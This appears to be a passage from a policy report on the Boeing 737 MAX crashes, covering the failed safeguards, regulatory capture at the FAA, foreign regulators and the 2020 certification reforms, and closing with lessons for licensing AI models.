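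On 10 March 2019 a false sensor reading set off MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX. The plane crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, later told the committee that what the agency learned after the Lion Air crash had not raised serious red flags for him, because the design relied on pilots to intervene.

### Why did each safeguard fail?

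Competition with Airbus influenced the whole programme, but it doesn't explain every failure equally well.

| Safeguard | How it failed | Best-supported explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Two sensors | MCAS used only one | Mistaken belief that pilots would cope; little direct evidence of cost-cutting |
| Warning that the sensors disagreed | It didn't work on most aircraft | A software error, then Boeing's decision to delay the repair |
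| Pilots' manual and training | They left out MCAS | Commercial pressure, with strong documentary evidence for training |
| Boeing's authorised representatives | They didn't pass on concerns | A conflict of interest; evidence of direct pressure is mixed |
| FAA design review | Key officials missed the redesign | Poor information from Boeing and within the FAA, and too few specialists |
| Lion Air's maintenance log | It didn't mention the switches | The captain's omission, with no known link to competition |
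| FAA response to the first crash | The MAX kept flying | Too much confidence in pilots; no direct evidence of commercial influence |

Better training might not have been enough to prevent the crashes. Boeing had told airlines about MCAS four months before the Ethiopian crash, and the crew still lost control. Simulator practice would probably have helped more than a written description, but a Boeing test pilot had struggled in a simulator. The decision to rely on one sensor may therefore have mattered more than the training, and the evidence linking that decision to competition is weaker than it is for the training.

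The committee attributes the FAA's poor oversight to regulatory capture. It also found that Boeing kept important facts from the agency, but a company can mislead a regulator that isn't captured. The FAA's general conduct is better evidence of capture. Its managers sided with Boeing against their own technical experts on several occasions, including one about lightning protection on the 787. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, 43% of respondents thought the agency delegated too much certification work to industry.

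In response to the committee's report, Boeing said it had "learned many hard lessons" from the accidents, according to Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020). Boeing changed MCAS to use both sensors and not to activate repeatedly. In January 2020 it recommended simulator training for MAX pilots, which it had spent years trying to avoid.

### Were foreign regulators an independent check?

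Regulators in other countries also had to approve the MAX before their airlines could fly it. Under agreements between governments, they accept much of the FAA's work on American aircraft, just as the FAA accepts much of Europe's work on Airbus. This saves years of duplicated testing. But foreign regulators relied on the FAA, and the FAA relied on Boeing, so facts that Boeing withheld from the FAA were likely to be missing from the other reviews too. Approvals from several countries therefore gave airlines much less independent confirmation than they seemed to.

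Neither the FAA nor foreign regulators grounded the MAX after the Lion Air crash. After the Ethiopian crash, China, the European Union, Canada and other regulators grounded it before the FAA did so on 13 March. The FAA had said it lacked the data to justify a grounding, while other regulators were willing to act on the resemblance between the two crashes.

These regulators may have found the decision easier because Boeing was a foreign manufacturer. Europe is also home to Airbus, although there is no evidence that this influenced its regulator. But grounding the aircraft was costly for airlines in their own countries too.

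The regulators were therefore more independent in deciding to ground the aircraft than in approving it. This may be because grounding an aircraft takes much less expertise. A regulator doesn't need to repeat years of engineering analysis to see that two new aircraft of the same model have crashed in similar ways.

The crashes made other countries less willing to rely on the FAA. Bellamy (2019) lists nine foreign authorities that joined the international review, including those of China, Brazil and Indonesia. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* describes the review's findings as a blow to the FAA's long-established primacy. The grounding lasted 20 months, according to NBC Bay Area, and the FAA ended it in November 2020. Europe's regulator carried out its own review and waited until January 2021 to clear the plane, and China waited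 longer.

### The reforms of 2020

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which addresses several of these failures. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command, a description that fits MCAS almost exactly. The FAA must approve each new authorised representative, and the law prohibits managers from interfering with representatives' work. The FAA must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about pilot behaviour before delegating decisions on critical new features.

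But manufacturers still employ the representatives, so the basic conflict of interest persists. Two months after the law passed, the inspector general warned that "much work remains" (Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*).

Congress soon relaxed one of the new requirements. The Act barred the FAA from approving airliners without a modern alerting system after December 2022, but Boeing had not finished certifying two more versions of the MAX by then. After Boeing lobbied, Congress exempted both versions in exchange for other safety improvements. Boeing argued, reasonably, that pilots would be safer if every MAX had a similar cockpit, but the exemption also spared the company an expensive redesign.

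In 2019 the FAA took over from Boeing the job of issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX, and assigned it to its own inspectors. In January 2024 a panel blew off a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had not reinstalled the bolts that held it in place, and the FAA limited how many MAXs Boeing could build each month. In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's delegated authority for three years. That September it let Boeing issue final certificates for some MAXs again, with Boeing and the FAA taking alternate weeks.

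As of June 2026, two of the 14 recommendations the inspector general made in 2021 were still open. One was that the FAA update its rules on adding new technology to existing designs, because weakness in those rules had made MCAS easier to overlook.

### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

The MAX is an exception in an industry with an excellent safety record. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no accident on a US passenger airline killed more than one person, although Boeing and Airbus competed fiercely throughout. Competition therefore doesn't always undermine a licensing system. Like the shipping and chemical accidents that Rasmussen studied, the MAX case shows how competition can do so, but it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

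Aviation regulators have advantages that AI regulators would lack. They have agreed standards, such as the FAA's guidance that a failure capable of destroying an airliner should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for an AI model. Aviation also has permanent accident investigators, who recover flight recorders and publish what they find. No public agency has the job of investigating AI accidents, so OpenAI and two outside groups examined the Hugging Face break-in instead.

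The financial incentives are also stronger in aviation. A crash is impossible to hide, and airlines can demand compensation or buy from a competitor. By January 2020 the two crashes had cost Boeing nearly $19 billion, far more than it could have lost under the Southwest contract. The company was rich enough to pay, so liability should have deterred it. Liability probably failed because managers who were confident that pilots would cope didn't think they were risking a crash.

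The FAA missed the dangers of MCAS despite its long experience, so a new AI regulator may miss far more. But aviation regulators were once inexperienced too, and they improved by studying one accident after another. AI regulators could learn from small failures in the same way, though they would have less time because developers release new models every few months. A large enough catastrophe might also leave no opportunity to apply the lesson.

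AI licensing would also face a problem like the one with amended certificates. Developers update their models constantly, and a regulator couldn't do a full review for every change, so it would have to decide which changes needed a new licence. A developer in close competition with others would then have the same reason to call a new model a minor update as Boeing had to call MCAS an addition to Speed Trim.
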